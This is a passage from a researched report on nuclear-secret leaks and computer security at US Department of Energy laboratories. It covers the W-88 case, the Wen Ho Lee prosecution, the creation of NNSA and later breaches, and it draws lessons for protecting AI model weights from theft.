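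|---|---|---|---|
| Cox committee | Yes, on seven warheads | Yes, mostly | Yes, it saved years of work |
| April damage assessment | Yes, at least basic design information | China targeted the laboratories, but also used many other sources | It probably sped up development, but no new weapons were in service |
| President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board | Yes | Possibly, but many other organisations had it | Agreed with the damage assessment |
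| Johnston and colleagues | Perhaps, if the walk-in document went beyond public sources | Not shown | Not shown, and the effect on American security would be small |

### Where the information came from

The middle claim matters most for judging the laboratories, and it has the patchiest evidence.

The best-documented leak involved Peter Lee, a physicist who admitted in 1997 that he had described classified Los Alamos research to Chinese nuclear scientists during a visit in 1985. The research used lasers to imitate thermonuclear explosions on a small scale. The information was not a warhead design, and DOE had declassified it by the time he confessed. A judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house.

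The neutron bomb case is less clear. In 1990 the press reported that China had taken data on the weapon from Livermore around the end of the 1970s. The scientist under suspicion lost his job, but prosecutors never had enough evidence to charge him. The Cox committee blamed a weapons laboratory for a second loss of neutron bomb secrets in the mid-1990s. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press accounts of what seems to be the same case, found it uncertain whether any laboratory was involved.

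The President's advisers pointed out that key technical information about the W-88 warhead had been available since at least 1983 to many government and military offices, as well as to private contractors. That is not surprising, because the people who build a missile need to know a good deal about the warhead that has to fit it.

Investigators nevertheless looked almost entirely at the laboratories. The walk-in document described several warheads, but DOE and the FBI opened only one investigation, limited to one warhead, bomb designers at the laboratories and a four-year period. DOE compared a list of people who had worked on the W-88 with a list of those who had travelled to China or met Chinese scientists, a method that could only identify suspects who had worked on the warhead. This led it to Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom prosecutors later charged with mishandling files but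 never with espionage.

The FBI widened its search in April 1999. By October 2000 it was concentrating on the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that China had acquired more secrets about missiles, including their heat shields, than about nuclear warheads. A Senate committee that examined the investigation took no position on whether anyone had compromised the W-88, but concluded that DOE, the FBI and the Justice Department had handled the case badly.

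By February 2006, when the Congressional Research Service updated its account, nobody had been charged with giving W-88 secrets to China. More than ten years after the walk-in, investigators had not publicly established what China had obtained, where it came from or who supplied it. The W-88 case is therefore good evidence that American nuclear secrets reached China, but it does little to show that a laboratory lost them.

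The failure to trace the leak is worrying in itself. Copying a secret leaves the original in place, so the owner may learn of the theft only when the copy turns up elsewhere. The United States learned of this loss because China, for whatever reason, showed it the evidence. A thief who copied a model's weights and ran them privately might never reveal such evidence.

### The Rudman panel

On 18 March 1999, President Clinton had asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for its own inquiry. The board's chairman, former senator Warren Rudman, led a panel of four. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 people in three months and published their findings in June as *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The panel examined DOE's management and did not try to determine who had leaked the W-88 information.

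The panel found that hardly anyone at DOE could say who was in charge of security. Congress had created the department in 1977 from more than 40 agencies and offices, many of which carried on much as before. When the panel asked senior officials to whom they were accountable, they always answered, "It depends." Until a reorganisation early in 1999, Sandia answered to nine DOE security organisations. Field offices with their own priorities and political connections sat between headquarters and the laboratories. If a contractor neglected security, DOE had few effective penalties short of cancelling the contract.

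DOE also had a long history of receiving warnings and doing little about them. It had gone through nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. A task force under Secretary James Watkins produced security reforms in 1990, but most were gone two years later under a new administration. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of reforms in 1996, which DOE dropped after he left. Even after President Clinton ordered DOE in February 1998 to strengthen its counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, the laboratories did not receive the plan for doing so until March 1999.

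Security money had gone mainly to fences and guns. Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed guard, while in 1997 DOE spent only $2.3 million of its $3.7 million department-wide counterintelligence budget. The panel thought that foreign agents probably could not force their way into a weapons laboratory, but could apply for a pass, walk in and talk to people there.

### Computers in the panel's findings

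The panel's most telling example of an ignored warning came from 1986, when DOE's inspectors reported that a user at one weapons laboratory could relabel a classified computer file as unclassified without anyone noticing and move it to the open part of the system. In April 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that someone had transferred classified weapons codes at Los Alamos to an unclassified computer.

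Many other warnings had come in between. By 1991, DOE inspections had found more than 220 weaknesses in computer systems at 16 sites. An internal review in 1994 found that people using unclassified computers were still compromising classified information. In July 1998, DOE adopted a plan to correct this, but several more cases followed.

In 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that one laboratory, instructed to check outgoing email for secrets, checked the messages but not the attachments. At another, foreign nationals living off site could dial in to the unclassified network without any monitoring. In April Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had shut down the classified computers at all three weapons laboratories for a security review. Two months later, the panel wrote, an employee could still copy secret weapons information to a tape and walk out with it, a method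 that could also be used to take a model's weights today.

Controls and record-keeping for classified documents were also so weak that the laboratories periodically had to declare thousands of them lost. Even a well-run investigation would have struggled to find out who had seen a particular secret ten years earlier. The missing audit trail on Argonne's open supercomputers could create the same problem for an investigation into a stolen checkpoint.

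Panofsky mocked the panel's fierce tone as "purple prose". The panel acknowledged that the hard evidence pointed to "only sporadic penetrations" by foreign intelligence services, so it was mostly describing opportunities for theft rather than thefts. Johnston and colleagues also objected that neither the panel nor the Cox committee clearly distinguished making a leak harder from preventing one. Better barriers between networks would prevent accidental leaks and slow a thief, but a cleared scientist could still memorise secrets. This objection is weaker for model weights because nobody can memorise them.

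### The creation of NNSA

The panel had concluded that DOE could not reform itself, even under an energetic secretary. It wanted Congress to move the weapons laboratories into a new agency, either a semi-autonomous one inside DOE whose director answered only to the secretary, or a fully independent one like NASA. Officials had considered similar choices in 1976 and 1985 and left the laboratories where they were.

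In either version, the director would serve for at least five years and have separate chiefs for security and counterintelligence. The laboratories would no longer deal with DOE's field offices, but contractors would still run them, because the panel thought this helped attract good scientists. The panel took its ideas about security from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. The office's security officials took part in decisions at every level and had a vote equal to a programme manager's.

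Richardson resisted at first, saying a new agency would undermine his authority. In July 1999 he accepted a semi-autonomous agency on condition that he controlled it, and the Senate approved such a plan 96 to 1. The final law, part of that year's defence authorisation act, gave the agency more independence than he wanted. According to Senator Carl Levin, the secretary could direct its head but not its staff. Clinton signed the law on 5 October, criticised its provisions on the agency, and told Richardson to do the new administrator's job until further notice. The agency, NNSA, came into being on 1 March 2000.

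Congress intended NNSA mainly to fix the divided authority over the weapons laboratories. One person would be responsible for them, with a clear mission and no other DOE business to handle. In theory, this would also help with the ignored warnings, because Congress would know whom to blame.

Richardson's plan for setting up the agency had some DOE officials hold the same job in both organisations, including in security and counterintelligence, and left the field offices largely as they were. The Congressional Research Service reports that a House Armed Services Committee panel concluded the plan would "violate key provisions of the law". Spratt, a panel member, agreed that the plan fell short but thought his colleagues should also have asked whether the law was workable.

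As the Rudman panel had said, a new chain of command could not by itself fix the computer networks or change how scientists felt about security. The panel expected the attitudes of the people working in the laboratories to matter more than "laws, regulations, or management charts". The new agency also did not take over the Office of Science's laboratories, including Argonne and Oak Ridge.

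## The Wen Ho Lee case: how the files left and why the prosecution collapsed

Wen Ho Lee had transferred the weapons codes that Richardson spoke of in April 1999. By then, DOE and the FBI already suspected him, on thin evidence, of giving China the W-88 design. (He is not the Peter Lee who confessed in 1997.) Lee was born in Taiwan, became an American citizen in 1974 and joined Los Alamos in 1978. From the early 1980s he worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, on programs that simulate how materials flow in an explosion. He had a Q clearance, so he could reach the codes without breaking in.

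### From red to green

According to the *Indictment* filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, the laboratory's computing system had four colour-coded partitions. The Open (green) partition was for unclassified work and required no clearance. Only people with a Q clearance could use the Secure (red) partition, which ran both classified and unclassified jobs. The Administrative (blue) and National Security (yellow) partitions played no part in the case.

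Until 1995, one storage system served all four. Users on the green side could not open red files, but scientists on the red side could move files down to green, and they had a good reason to do so. A scientist might take unclassified data up to the red partition for its computing power, run a calculation, and bring the results back. Before moving a file down, the scientist had to confirm that it contained nothing classified, but the system did not verify this.

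Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh later told Congress how Lee used this route (Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Statement for the Record*). He bundled the files he wanted into archive files in a red directory and saved each archive with the command "CL=U", which labelled it unclassified. A computer called Machine C then moved it to the green side, where Lee stored it in his own directory. He usually deleted the mislabelled red copy. DOE inspectors had warned of this method in 1986.

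Lee moved 19 archives in 1993 and 1994, of which 15 contained Secret Restricted Data and four Confidential. They included:

- source codes, the programs that simulate a nuclear explosion;
- input files, which give the exact dimensions and materials of a particular weapon;
- data files on how materials behave at extreme temperatures and densities.

A simulation needs all of these to run.

Lee's own computer had no tape drive at the time, so he used a colleague's computer in another division. Dat' reports in *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* that an FBI agent testified that this computer was in a trailer whose doors often stood open day and night. The colleague had written down his login name and password for Lee. The colleague's computer couldn't reach the red partition, but the files were no longer there. Lee copied 17 of the 19 archives onto nine tapes in the evenings and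 on weekends.

In 1997 Lee made a tenth tape, Tape N, directly from the classified system. Los Alamos had begun to allow tape drives on classified computers, and its computer staff had installed one on Lee's, although he was by then the main suspect in an espionage investigation. Tape N held the newest code for designing the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon and experimental data for checking the code's results.

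The ten tapes held 806 megabytes, or roughly 400,000 pages. According to *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*, the downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. A 10-gigabit connection could now transfer all of it in under a second. AuroraGPT, a small language model, is about 17 times as large as the tapes' contents.

### How many tapes

Published counts of the tapes differ, mostly because they cover different things. Orr's *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case* gives the same totals as Dat', and both are higher than the grand jury's.

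| Count | Made | Found | Missing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand jury, December 1999 | 10 | 3 | 7 | Tapes with Restricted Data |
| Dat' and Orr, 2000 | 15 | 6 | 9 | Apparently every tape, classified or not |
| Reno and Freeh, September 2000 | Unknown | 3 | 7, possibly 14 or more | Tapes with Restricted Data, plus copies |

Agents found six tapes in the office Lee used after leaving X Division, but only three had ever held classified data. A notebook at his home listed Tapes A to M and mentioned Tape N. Ten of those 14 tapes contained Restricted Data, and the other four were not part of the charges. The fifteenth tape doesn't fit the lettering, so it was presumably not part of the lettered series.

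The last row reflects Lee's disclosure, just before he pleaded guilty, that he had copied at least some of the tapes. Reno and Freeh admitted that the FBI would probably never have discovered this on its own.

### Six years on an open network

Some of the files stayed on the open system for up to six years. In 1995 Los Alamos split its storage into open and secure networks, but Lee's archives were already on the open side. Anyone on the internet who had his user number and password, or who hacked into the system, could have reached them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), by a subcommittee under Senator Arlen Specter, cites a press report of more than 300 foreign attacks on DOE's unclassified systems in the nine months to June 1998. Neither the subcommittee nor the FBI produced evidence that an intruder had opened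 Lee's files.

In 1993, a Los Alamos monitoring program called Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Recording flagged Lee's transfers. The program profiled each user's habits and flagged departures from them. A DOE official knew about this but told neither the FBI nor the department's own counterintelligence staff. DOE later explained that the program flagged about 180 users a week, and that many scientists were moving data at the time because the laboratory was changing its computers.

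Nobody investigated each alert, which is understandable given how many there were, but the subcommittee pointed out that someone could have compared the flagged users with the people already under investigation. That would have taken minutes and would probably have caught Lee, whom the FBI began investigating again in 1994 and the program flagged again in 1997. The FBI first heard of the alerts in April 1999. The program's records for 1994 had gone missing.

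Other records survived, and they made the criminal case possible. Few users knew that the storage system logged every transfer under their user number, and these logs let investigators retrace Lee's steps years later. Investigators also recovered most of what he had tried to erase. Lee deleted more than 360 files in January and February 1999 and called the computer help desk to ask why some of them were "not going away". The staff, who did not know what the files were, told him how to also remove the backup copies. An FBI agent later testified that the bureau had come within days of losing the material permanently.

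### Looking for a different crime

Lee first came to the FBI's attention in 1982, when he telephoned a Livermore scientist whose line the bureau was tapping. In *Lee's Free, But Mystery Remains*, Wise identifies the scientist as the suspect in the neutron bomb case. Lee offered to find out who had informed on the man. He denied making the call until agents told him they had recorded it, and then helped them investigate the scientist. DOE's security office had recommended taking away Lee's access to secrets, but he kept it, and the FBI closed his case in 1984.

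In 1994 a leading Chinese weapons scientist visited Los Alamos and greeted Lee as a friend, although Lee had never reported meeting him. A source told the FBI that Lee had helped the Chinese with computer codes. Lee was copying software at the time, but no agent followed up on the tip by looking at his computer. In November 1995 the FBI put its investigation of Lee on hold to wait for DOE's inquiry into the W-88.

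That inquiry reported in May 1996 that Lee and his wife Sylvia, who had also worked at Los Alamos, were "the most logical suspects". It also listed other possible suspects and recommended a wider investigation, but the FBI concentrated on the Lees. The FBI's Albuquerque office later estimated that about 250 people a year had access to the W-88 information.

Reno asked a federal prosecutor, Randy Bellows, to find out what had gone wrong. His group, the Attorney General's Review Team, concluded in 2000 that the investigation "went awry" from the start and that DOE staff had made significant misrepresentations to the FBI. Among other things, DOE had overstated how far its experts agreed that espionage explained China's progress. The government published the Bellows report only after removing many passages, including an entire chapter, according to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report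 on Wen Ho Lee Probe*.

In November 1996 the FBI asked DOE's counterintelligence staff for access to Lee's computer. Lee had signed a form in 1995 consenting to monitoring, but the official responsible did not find it, and the FBI's lawyers decided they needed a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Justice Department must approve each application before it goes to the special court that issues these warrants, and in August 1997 its lawyers refused. They said the FBI had not shown that the Lees had passed on the W-88 information, and that it had little evidence that they were currently spying.

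Bellows and the subcommittee thought the refusal was a mistake, because the FBI needed only probable cause and the lawyers were asking for something closer to proof. The official who reviewed the refusal had never handled such a request before. The department obtained about 800 of these warrants a year, and nobody could remember the court turning one down. Reno and Freeh called it a good-faith disagreement. The application did contain a serious error, stating that the FBI had not used Lee's help in the 1980s when it had.

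Surveillance might well have exposed the copying, although Bellows cautioned that nobody could know. The FBI would then have found it while investigating Lee over the W-88, where the evidence against him was weak. Freeh told DOE twice in 1997 that the investigation no longer required Lee to stay in his job, but DOE left him there, with full access, for another 14 months.

DOE suddenly arranged a polygraph (lie detector) test for Lee in December 1998, while the Cox committee was questioning its officials. A contractor gave the test on 23 December and reported that Lee had passed, but the laboratory still suspended his access to X Division. Lee tried to get back in five times that evening, once at 3:30 the next morning, and 12 more times by 10 February. He later told investigators that the missing tapes had been in his X Division office on 23 December. Nobody had looked for them there, and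 the FBI's Albuquerque office, relying on the test, prepared to close the case.

No other examiner could confirm that Lee had passed. FBI specialists considered the result a failure or at best inconclusive. One of the contractor's mistakes was making the control questions, which are meant to provoke little reaction, too similar to the questions about spying. Richard Keifer, a former head of the FBI's polygraph programme, had called the scores "crystal clear" in Lee's favour on CBS News. After studying the charts, he told the Senate they were inconclusive and complained that CBS had quoted him out of context. The subcommittee was right that Lee had not passed, but an inconclusive test is not evidence of guilt.

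The FBI gave Lee its own polygraph test on 10 February 1999, and its examiner judged him deceptive when he denied passing on weapons codes or W-88 information. That day he deleted 310 files. The FBI didn't ask to search his office for nearly three more weeks. Los Alamos fired him on 8 March, and about two weeks later investigators noticed a list of suspicious file names in a notebook from the office. By September the FBI had quietly separated the copying from the W-88 case.

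### Fifty-nine counts

On 10 December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, none of them for passing secrets to a foreign country. The number is so large because prosecutors charged him once for each archive and four times for each tape:

19 archives + (10 tapes × 4) = 59 counts

| Counts | Charge | What Lee must have intended |
|---|---|---|
| 1–29 | Tampering with, concealing or removing Restricted Data | To injure the United States and help a foreign nation |
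| 30–39 | Acquiring Restricted Data | The same |
| 40–49 | Gathering national defence information | To obtain the information, with reason to believe it would be kept unlawfully |
| 50–59 | Keeping national defence information | To keep it wilfully and not hand it over |

The last 20 counts were fairly easy to prove, because the logs and the notebook showed what Lee had done. The first 39 required a jury to decide his intent. John Kelly, the chief federal prosecutor in New Mexico, had warned Washington in May that intent would be difficult to prove. Officials there still alleged that Lee intended both to injure the United States and to help a foreign country, although they could have alleged just one.

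Prosecutors had no direct evidence of either. They pointed to the secrecy, the deletions, and letters Lee had written looking for work abroad. They also argued that depriving the country of exclusive control over its nuclear secrets was an injury in itself. Lee's lead lawyer, Mark Holscher, suggested that a scientist might not want to open and close a safe every morning and night. Convenience could explain files on an open network, but it is a poor explanation for the tapes or for the three classified documents in Lee's office from which someone had cut, covered or deleted the markings.

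### What the files were, and what they were worth

When Lee copied the files, they were in a category called "Protect as Restricted Data". Laboratories used this category for large volumes of computer output in which the small amount of potentially classified material was hard to identify. The government later determined that the 19 archives contained Secret or Confidential Restricted Data.

Restricted Data is "born secret", so the later decision did not make an innocent act criminal after the fact. But the vaguer label helped Lee's lawyers argue that he had not knowingly taken the country's greatest secrets. They also got Paul Robinson, the president of Sandia, to agree in court that Secret information could be sent by registered mail if wrapped twice.

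The experts disagreed sharply about the value of the files. Stephen Younger, who ran the weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance". Robinson pointed out that Lee had placed each code next to the subroutines it needed, so a recipient would need little more instruction. But Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had doubted that anyone would trust stolen codes, objected to the government's description, and John Richter, a veteran weapons scientist, testified that 99% of the information was unclassified.

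Richter later told the subcommittee that he had meant only the codes, not the data on materials, but still thought the loss "marginally harmful, at worst". He was not a neutral witness, as he had been the first to suggest, in 1995, that China might have significant W-88 information, and he told a reporter that if he had helped to free Lee, "that's a payback". The defence experts had not examined the tapes. Wise quotes a specialist who considered the codes worthless without test data, which Wise believed Lee had not taken, but Reno and Freeh listed nuclear test data among the files.

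In April 1999 a technical expert helping the FBI gave a more moderate estimate. The expert said the files were not enough for a foreign power to build or duplicate an American weapon, but would save it years of research and testing. This assessment seems the most believable, because a weapons programme depends heavily on experience that files don't contain. By this estimate, the loss was serious but would not by itself have changed the balance of power.

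### How the case fell apart

Judge James Parker refused Lee bail in December 1999, after prosecutors argued that he could tell a foreign agent where the tapes were with a phrase as innocent as "Uncle Wen says hello". Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement. His family could visit for an hour a week, with an FBI agent listening, and until July the jail kept him in chains even when he exercised.

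Reno and Freeh said that the jail treated other segregated prisoners the same way and that they had met many of Lee's requests, including one for an agent who understood Mandarin. But the government knew about the tapes by June 1999 and never asked to monitor Lee's calls in the six months before his arrest. The Senate Judiciary Committee could not reconcile this with the warnings in court, and it asked whether the harsh conditions were meant to force a confession.

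The prosecution's position got much worse in August 2000. Lee's lawyers wanted to show that much of the material was already public, that some codes had flaws, and that the codes related to his job and were hard to use without manuals, which required discussing classified information in front of a jury.

The Classified Information Procedures Act sets out how a court handles this problem. Before trial, the judge decides which secrets are relevant to the defence. Prosecutors can offer an unclassified substitute, such as a summary. If the judge finds the substitute inadequate, prosecutors can appeal, reveal the information or drop the case. On 1 August Parker ruled that flaws in the codes were relevant, as was a comparison between Lee's input files and a real weapon blueprint. He gave the government two weeks to propose substitutes.

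Lee's lawyers had promised prosecutors a "long, slow death march" under this law. Officials call the tactic graymail, because it makes the government choose between dropping its case and revealing its secrets. It can also be an honest defence, because if prosecutors claim that a file is an electronic blueprint, the accused has to be able to show that it isn't. Reno had already assured a White House meeting in December 1999 that prosecutors would drop the case rather than show the files in full in open court.

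Later that month the FBI's lead agent, Robert Messemer, corrected his earlier testimony. He had testified that Lee got to use his colleague's computer by saying he wanted to copy a résumé, when Lee had actually said he wanted to copy some files. Parker had cited the résumé story when he refused bail. On 24 August he ordered Lee's release, but an appeals court put the order on hold. The government was also due to give Parker a large number of documents about whether it had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity.

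It never had to, because Lee pleaded guilty on 13 September to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already spent in jail. Lee agreed to explain under oath what had happened to the tapes, to take another polygraph test and to cooperate for a year. He said he had destroyed the tapes. They were still missing when the subcommittee reported in December 2001.

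According to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*, Parker said in court, "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee, for the unfair manner" in which he was detained. Parker said the top decision-makers in the Justice and Energy departments had "embarrassed our entire nation". He did not apologize for the conviction, and he still called the offence a serious crime.

The government might have reached a similar plea agreement nine months earlier. On the morning of the indictment, Holscher had offered to have Lee take a polygraph to show that he had not given the tapes to anyone. Reno and Freeh replied that Lee's earlier offers had come with unacceptable conditions. The subcommittee thought the agreement was reasonable but could very likely have come much sooner.

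### Spy, scapegoat or neither

Reno and Freeh stood by all 59 counts. They argued that Lee had not been careless, because he had spent 70 days defeating a computer's safeguards, stripped classification marks from documents and lied about it. They stressed that the complete set of design files had previously existed only on two highly secure computer systems at weapons laboratories. They were defending their own decisions, but the logs support their claim that the copying was deliberate.

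Lee's defenders stress that the government never proved he gave the files to anyone. The Nation's *No Defense* credits Parker with rescuing him from prosecutors' deceptions. Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, swore that investigators had picked Lee because he was ethnic Chinese and that they had ignored white colleagues with similar contacts. The subcommittee rejected Vrooman's claim. DOE's list of suspects had included white scientists, and Vrooman had reason to blame others because DOE had disciplined him over the case.

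Still, the FBI stated in its application to search Lee's home that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targets ethnic Chinese people abroad. The subcommittee considered this a fact about China's methods, not a claim about Lee. That distinction is weak, because the FBI was still counting his ancestry as grounds for suspicion. The plea ended the case before a court could decide what role his ancestry had played, and the question later affected the laboratories' efforts to recruit Asian American scientists.

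Lee's false statements and unreported contacts would have justified investigating him whatever his background. He deliberately copied the files and put them at great risk. Nobody has shown that a foreign government received them. The US government treated him much more harshly before trial than it could justify.

### Prosecuting someone who copies files

A computer can log a transfer to tape, but not whether someone later hands that tape to another person. The FBI interviewed over 1,000 people and examined more than a million computer files without finding direct evidence that Lee had passed anything on. Other cases against laboratory scientists had run into similar trouble. The Livermore suspect never faced charges, and the government convicted Peter Lee only after he confessed. Prosecutors can therefore charge a scientist with possession, which may bring a light sentence, or try to prove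 a motive that only the scientist knows.

A prosecution also can't recover a secret, and Lee had made his first tapes six years before his arrest. Freeh said openly that finding out what had happened to them mattered more than punishing Lee, which gave Lee considerable bargaining power. The threat of prison may deter some people from copying files, but it didn't stop Lee, who had signed a statement acknowledging that mishandling secrets could be a crime.

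Someone who copied unclassified model weights would face different laws. The Atomic Energy Act would not apply unless the weights held Restricted Data. The law on national defence information doesn't mention classification, but courts have generally limited it to information that the government closely guards. The most natural choice is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes it a crime to copy a trade secret without permission, even if the thief never passes it on. Prosecutors must prove either that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, or that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically while harming the owner. In the second case, the secret must also relate to a product or service in commerce, which a laboratory's research model might not. Theft of government property and computer fraud are other possible charges, but since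 a Supreme Court ruling in 2021 the computer fraud law has not covered people who misuse files they were allowed to open. The Economic Espionage Act does require judges to protect the secret during a trial. But it covers only information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and a team that left its checkpoint in a directory open to every user of Frontier would struggle to show that it had done so.

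## Lost media and network intrusions since 2000

After Wen Ho Lee's downloads were discovered in 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered Los Alamos and similar sites to make it physically impossible to move classified files onto unclassified devices. In 2006, an archivist at Los Alamos copied classified files to a memory stick and took it home. Since 2000, intruders have also got into DOE's networks through fraudulent emails or weaknesses in software the department had bought.

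### Trusted people and portable media

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to move two hard drives to a fireproof vault and found them missing. Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000) reports that they turned up on 16 June behind a photocopier, in an area investigators had already searched. The copier was in X Division, where Lee had worked.

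The drives were about the size of a deck of cards and fit into laptops used by the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, the specialists who would disable a terrorist's nuclear device. According to Arms Control Today, the drives held technical information on American and Russian weapons.

In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, Baker and Hamilton (2000) reported on the case to the president and the energy secretary. They could not establish how the drives had left their vault, or whether they had been behind the copier all along. The drives might have been missing since the last full inventory in January. Employees should have reported the loss within eight hours, but the laboratory's director did not hear of it until 1 June. Some staff argued that the drives were not truly missing until 30 May, when staff confirmed that a sister laboratory did not have them. Baker and Hamilton thought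 this argument showed a lack of understanding of the rules, or of respect for them.

Richardson told senators there was no evidence of espionage and ordered the encryption of classified drives, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). The lack of evidence offered limited reassurance because nobody knew where the drives had been. Prosecutors had charged no one by January 2002.

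Baker and Hamilton also argued that putting so many secrets on one drive made its loss more dangerous, even if each document only needed a Secret marking. They wanted DOE to classify such collections by their combined sensitivity. The same argument applies to a model fine-tuned on thousands of classified documents.

The 2006 case involved a project to scan old weapons documents so that researchers could search them. Jessica Quintana, a 22-year-old with a Q clearance, did the scanning for a subcontractor in one of the laboratory's vault-type rooms. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2007), around 27 July she printed classified pages, copied other files to a 1-gigabyte thumb drive and took everything home. Swartz writes in *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced* that she wanted to catch up on her work. Police found the drive in October during a drug search aimed at her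 roommate.

Published counts of what she took vary. Diverse: Issues in Higher Education quotes NNSA's penalty notice, which lists 1,219 pages and a dozen storage devices. Of these, 1,001 pages and four devices were secret. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted three memory sticks and 456 classified pages. NNSA's figures are probably more accurate because they followed a long investigation.

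No technical barrier stopped Quintana from copying the files. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* found that nobody had blocked the USB ports on the classified computers in her room. The laboratory had bought locking racks for such computers after an incident in 2002 but then decided that machines inside a vault did not need them. Many of the site's more than 2,700 classified work areas also had open ports.

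Richardson's 1999 order had never become part of DOE's or NNSA's permanent security policy. The security officer for the classified network was responsible for about 150 users spread over 22 square miles and did not know about the scanning project. NNSA's local office had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the contractor's systems, and they did not inspect the systems in person. The department's independent inspectors normally visited every two years but had not visited for about four, partly because of the laboratory's 2004 shutdown.

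After the raid, Los Alamos reported that it had secured nearly all the vulnerable ports, collected its flash drives and ordered staff to lock the racks. The inspector general had no time to verify this. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) imposed a $3 million fine on the University of California, which had run the laboratory until that June. The university settled for $2.8 million and accepted responsibility, according to NNSA's *NNSA Accepts University of California Settlement Offer for Deficiencies in Security Procedure* (2007). The new contractor, which included the university, was fined $300,000, Physics Today reports. Quintana pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and got two years' probation.

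Insiders can also leak secrets without taking a drive. In 2014 a judge sentenced Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos contract worker, to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to pass nuclear weapons data to someone she believed was a Venezuelan official, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Worker Sentenced for Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2014).

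### Phishing and a break-in through web servers

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into opening malicious files or giving up passwords. In April 2011 about 500 employees at Oak Ridge received a phishing email that seemed to be about their benefits. Hartman's *Protecting Accelerator Control Systems in the Face of Sophisticated Cyber Attacks* reports that about 10% clicked the link, which downloaded a program that exploited an unpatched flaw in Windows. One of these employees had high-level access to other computers, so the infection spread.

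Hartman, who worked at Oak Ridge, says the laboratory detected the intrusion four days later and decided to monitor it. On 15 April, just over a week after the email, the laboratory disconnected from the internet and stayed offline until 1 May. According to eWeek, the malware was dormant for a week before sending out any data. If both accounts are right, Oak Ridge was already monitoring the intrusion when the data was stolen.

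The intruders stole a "few megabytes" of data, according to Thomas Zacharia, Oak Ridge's deputy director. The data were encrypted, and Zacharia would not say what they contained. The intruders seem to have targeted business systems, and eWeek reported that the supercomputers and other sensitive networks stayed secure. The laboratory's neutron source, a large accelerator, kept running because staff could disconnect its control network from everything else.

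Oak Ridge had suffered a similar attack in 2007. ABC News' *Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs* reports that seven kinds of phishing email fooled about 11 employees. *Phishing Attack Hits National Labs* (Vaas, 2007) says the attackers may have obtained personal information on everyone who had visited the laboratory over 14 years. Training can reduce the number of people who click, but in 2011 one employee with the wrong permissions was enough to spread the infection.

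Intruders entered the network of Jefferson Lab in Virginia in May 2011 through two of the laboratory's public web servers. *Jefferson Lab Cyber Security Event* (Morris and Kowalski, 2012) gives the laboratory's own timeline. The attackers explored the network for five weeks, gained full administrative control of its Windows systems on 28 June, and began taking data the next night. Staff detected the intrusion on the morning of 30 June and then found that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was also under attack. Jefferson Lab had to change every password and reissue every smartcard, and did not restore all its web services until mid-August.

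### Weaknesses in suppliers' software

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to network management software sold by SolarWinds, a Texas company. Customers installed the code as part of routine updates, so careful employees were no defence. US authorities blamed Russia, which denied it. The attackers got into at least nine federal agencies and went unnoticed for months until a private company found them. *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails* (Suderman, 2021) reports that the government's own detection system, Einstein, had missed them.

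According to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), the department had found the malware on "business networks only", and it had not affected essential national security work. DOE disconnected the vulnerable software. According to The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*, a spokeswoman confirmed that the affected networks included some belonging to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Politico reported that the attack had also hit Sandia and Los Alamos. When E&E News asked the two laboratories about this for *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*, they referred to the department's statement.

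DOE issued that statement while it was still investigating. Three months later, a former official told Suderman that the hackers had obtained the private schedules of senior DOE officials, including Secretary Dan Brouillette. DOE replied, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Hackers Got DHS Head Chad Wolf’s Emails*, that it had found no evidence of a compromise on the network that held the schedules, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

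In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed in SharePoint, its document-sharing system. They only had to find organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had tampered with the product itself. Cyber Daily quotes DOE's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, as saying that the attack began affecting the department, "including the NNSA", on 18 July. Microsoft released patches the next day.

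Dietderich said that the department was "minimally impacted" because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw. He told ProPublica that the department knew of no sensitive or classified information being compromised. But the flaw could let an intruder access all of a server's SharePoint files and run programs on it, according to the federal cybersecurity agency. Cybersecurity Help's *US Nuclear agency targeted in SharePoint hack* explains that the attackers' scripts could also extract machine keys, the secret values a server uses to verify data. Unless administrators replace stolen keys, a thief may be able to get back in after the server is patched.

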